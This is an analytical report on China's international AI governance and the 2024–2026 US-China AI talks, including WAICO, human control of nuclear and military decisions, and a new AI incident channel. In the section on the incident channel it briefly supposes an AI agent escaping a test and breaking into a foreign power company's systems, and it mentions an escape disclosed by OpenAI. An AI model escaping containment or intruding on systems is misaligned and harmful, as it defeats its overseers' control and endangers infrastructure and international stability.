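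The promises Xi made alongside the founding are about access to AI. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars. It will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries an AI weather warning system. Governments that want engineers and flood warnings have good reason to join, but they would need another source to find out whether Kimi K3 can help make a pathogen.

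George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains and includes Japan, Britain and India. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology did not do particularly well. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but wants a broader range of countries to join before she believes in it.

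### Why governments come first abroad

At home, China's official texts call for companies, institutes and the public to share the work of safety under the state's direction. Abroad, China insists that the United Nations, an organisation of governments, should be "the main channel". In both cases, governments decide and everyone else contributes. But no authority stands above governments internationally, so China prefers a body where each government has a vote and none has to accept rules it dislikes.

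Companies and scientists have a role in China's proposals abroad, but none of the arrangements lets them overrule a government. The 2025 Action Plan encourages AI companies from different countries to compare their experience and cooperate on safety in particular fields. It also says research institutes should organise forums so that researchers, developers and regulators stay in touch. China supports the UN's scientific panel, which gives scientists an official advisory role. Companies probably have the most influence through international standards, which China's market regulator develops with leading companies and research institutions.

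China's international proposals use slightly more inclusive wording than its domestic texts. The 2023 Initiative uses the Chinese term for "multiple stakeholders" (多利益攸关方), which the domestic phrases do not include, but it also calls for "full respect" for differences between countries' policies. The English version of the Action Plan mentions stakeholders three times, while the Chinese version refers only to various "parties" or "actors". The Shanghai Declaration promises to include the public in decisions on AI through consultations and surveys. No major domestic text on AI safety promises the public as much, but the Declaration provides no way to hold governments to that promise.

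Choosing the UN also has practical advantages for Beijing. Developing countries are a majority there, and China has no seat in some of the smaller groups where Western governments coordinate. UN inspectors could not enter a Chinese laboratory without China's consent. But Beijing also works outside the UN. WAICO is a separate organisation, and China has discussed the most dangerous uses of AI directly with Washington.

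### From Geneva to Lima, and then silence

China did not want to talk to the United States about AI at first. A speaker on ChinaTalk who worked on the issue under President Joe Biden recalls "a cold shoulder" from Beijing, which resented American export controls. Chinese officials changed their minds after they realised that other countries expected leadership from the two strongest AI powers and that China would give up little by talking.

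The two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Carnegie concludes that the meeting made no meaningful progress, but Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls it a "pivotal step" because it set up a formal dialogue.

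That November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan's analysis, many observers took this as a sign that the dialogue could extend to broader strategic questions. The understanding is valuable because a false alarm in an automated system could kill millions of people. But it includes no way to verify compliance, and it covers only the final decision, not the systems that inform it. A president could still order a launch because an AI system had mistaken a weather rocket for an attack.

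The planned second round of talks never took place after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The ChinaTalk speaker says the new administration initially dismissed AI safety altogether. When Xi met Trump in South Korea that autumn, Xi said the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, but the two governments didn't agree to resume talks for another six months.

### What Chinese experts expected in 2026

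During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments. Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol on good practice, meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had held constructive exchanges and agreed to the dialogue. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the critical issues that got only "a light touch" at the summit.

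Chinese experts were hopeful but did not expect quick results, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Fudan's analysts thought the summit mattered less for settling disputes than for building a shared understanding of "bottom lines", the limits neither side should cross. They saw American chip policy as the easiest way to verify both sides' sincerity, and expected technical talks on one issue at a time. A commentary in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, favoured cooperation but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

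Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and he wanted to spread American practices and values to the rest of the world. But Fudan's analysts took his reference to "two AI superpowers" as the first public American admission that China was a peer. The dialogue therefore brought Beijing some prestige, whether or not it made AI safer.

By September some of the commentary was more suspicious. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. They expected more American restrictions, which soon followed.

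### What the two sides agreed in September and November

The first AI talks of Trump's second term apparently took place in New York on 20 September. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met there mainly to discuss trade, and their teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The article gives no other details about the AI talks.

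Xi and Trump met in Washington four days later. This time both governments published the same two results: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's list of outcomes, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), covers them in two sentences. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, finds no major breakthroughs but cites experts who valued the new working groups.

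The American and Chinese statements use different names for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound fake. China's release kept "artificial intelligence", as did Xi in November. A "super intelligence incident" in an American document could therefore be a chatbot leaking data, and need not involve a machine more capable than people.

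The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge. The article also says Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to protect America's lead.

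Xi and Trump then met for about an hour at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Xinhua reports this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention a separate round of the dialogue.

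The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If they did, they extended the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to warfare in general. But the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the agreement, and Bessent described it inconsistently. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which could still let drones choose their own targets once a human had approved the attack.

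| Meeting | What both governments reported on AI | What only the American side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on risks and governance | – |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new dialogue between governments | Talk of joint guardrails and a protocol against misuse by non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
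| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new agreement | Human involvement in military decisions; joint guardrails |

### What the incident channel could do

The channel is the most practical result, because an AI accident in one country could look like an attack to the other. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might retaliate. A call from Washington within the hour, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

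But Beijing might have nothing to tell Washington about an escape that did little damage, because no Chinese rule clearly requires the developer to report it. The American government has a similar problem, since the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's disclosure. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident. Neither has published a definition for the channel or named the agency that would receive the other's reports.

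Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the leaders will not be enough. Both governments also need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and make sure officials act on what they learn, or the result will be "a channel rather than a process". The warning is equally fair for both countries. In China, the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC and the police each have part of the job, and a vice-premier who handles trade has led the talks. In Washington, the Treasury is in charge, and senior officials change with each president.

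### Influence or shared danger

One explanation for China's talk of AI safety abroad is that it helps China win influence in developing countries. WAICO and the plans fit this explanation well, because most of what China has promised is training, infrastructure and technology, and every major text defends the right of all countries to develop AI and criticises restrictions that keep them from doing so. Costigan points out that the offer will appeal to most of the world, because most countries have no frontier laboratory and fear being left out.

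Seeking influence with other governments is a less convincing explanation for the language about losing control. A minister in Cambodia or Kazakhstan who wants cheap models and trained engineers gains little from a warning about runaway AI. China could have made the same offer without one, as it nearly did in the Action Plan. The warning is more likely to impress foreign scientists and customers. Xiaomeng Lu points to the more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state who signed a call for red lines in 2025. Appealing to them is also a way to seek influence, but with a different audience.

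The second explanation is that China and the United States face the same danger. Carnegie argues that people could use a dangerous model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, "whether a model is built in San Francisco or Shenzhen". If both governments believe this, they would be expected to cooperate first where they have a common enemy or both fear accidents. They have done roughly that, with an understanding on nuclear weapons, a channel for incidents and discussion of criminals and terrorists. The timing also fits this explanation. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model", and the US administration, which had dismissed AI safety a year earlier, was soon negotiating about it.

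In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted before one of the summits that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The Geneva talks support his suspicion, since the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about chips. The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with it. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies around the time of the May summit, but few orders followed. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. If Beijing had wanted the talks only as a way to get chips, that would have been a good moment to suspend them.

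Continuing to talk, however, requires little of either government, and neither has yet given up anything it values. They have not exchanged results from tests for deception or weapons, agreed on a point at which a developer must stop, or allowed outsiders to check a promise. In a "chips for safety" trade, the United States would loosen export controls in return for stronger Chinese safeguards. Both sides would then be making concessions, but the trade would be uneven because the United States could not take back chips already delivered, while a Chinese promise to test models carefully would be hard to verify and easy to abandon.

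The two governments are talking because they fear a shared danger, but their rivalry has kept them from agreeing on much. Bessent expressed both concerns in one interview, announcing the military understanding and saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. State security minister Chen Yixin had said much the same about American models two months earlier. Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A Chinese statement there confirming the military understanding would be a clear sign of progress.
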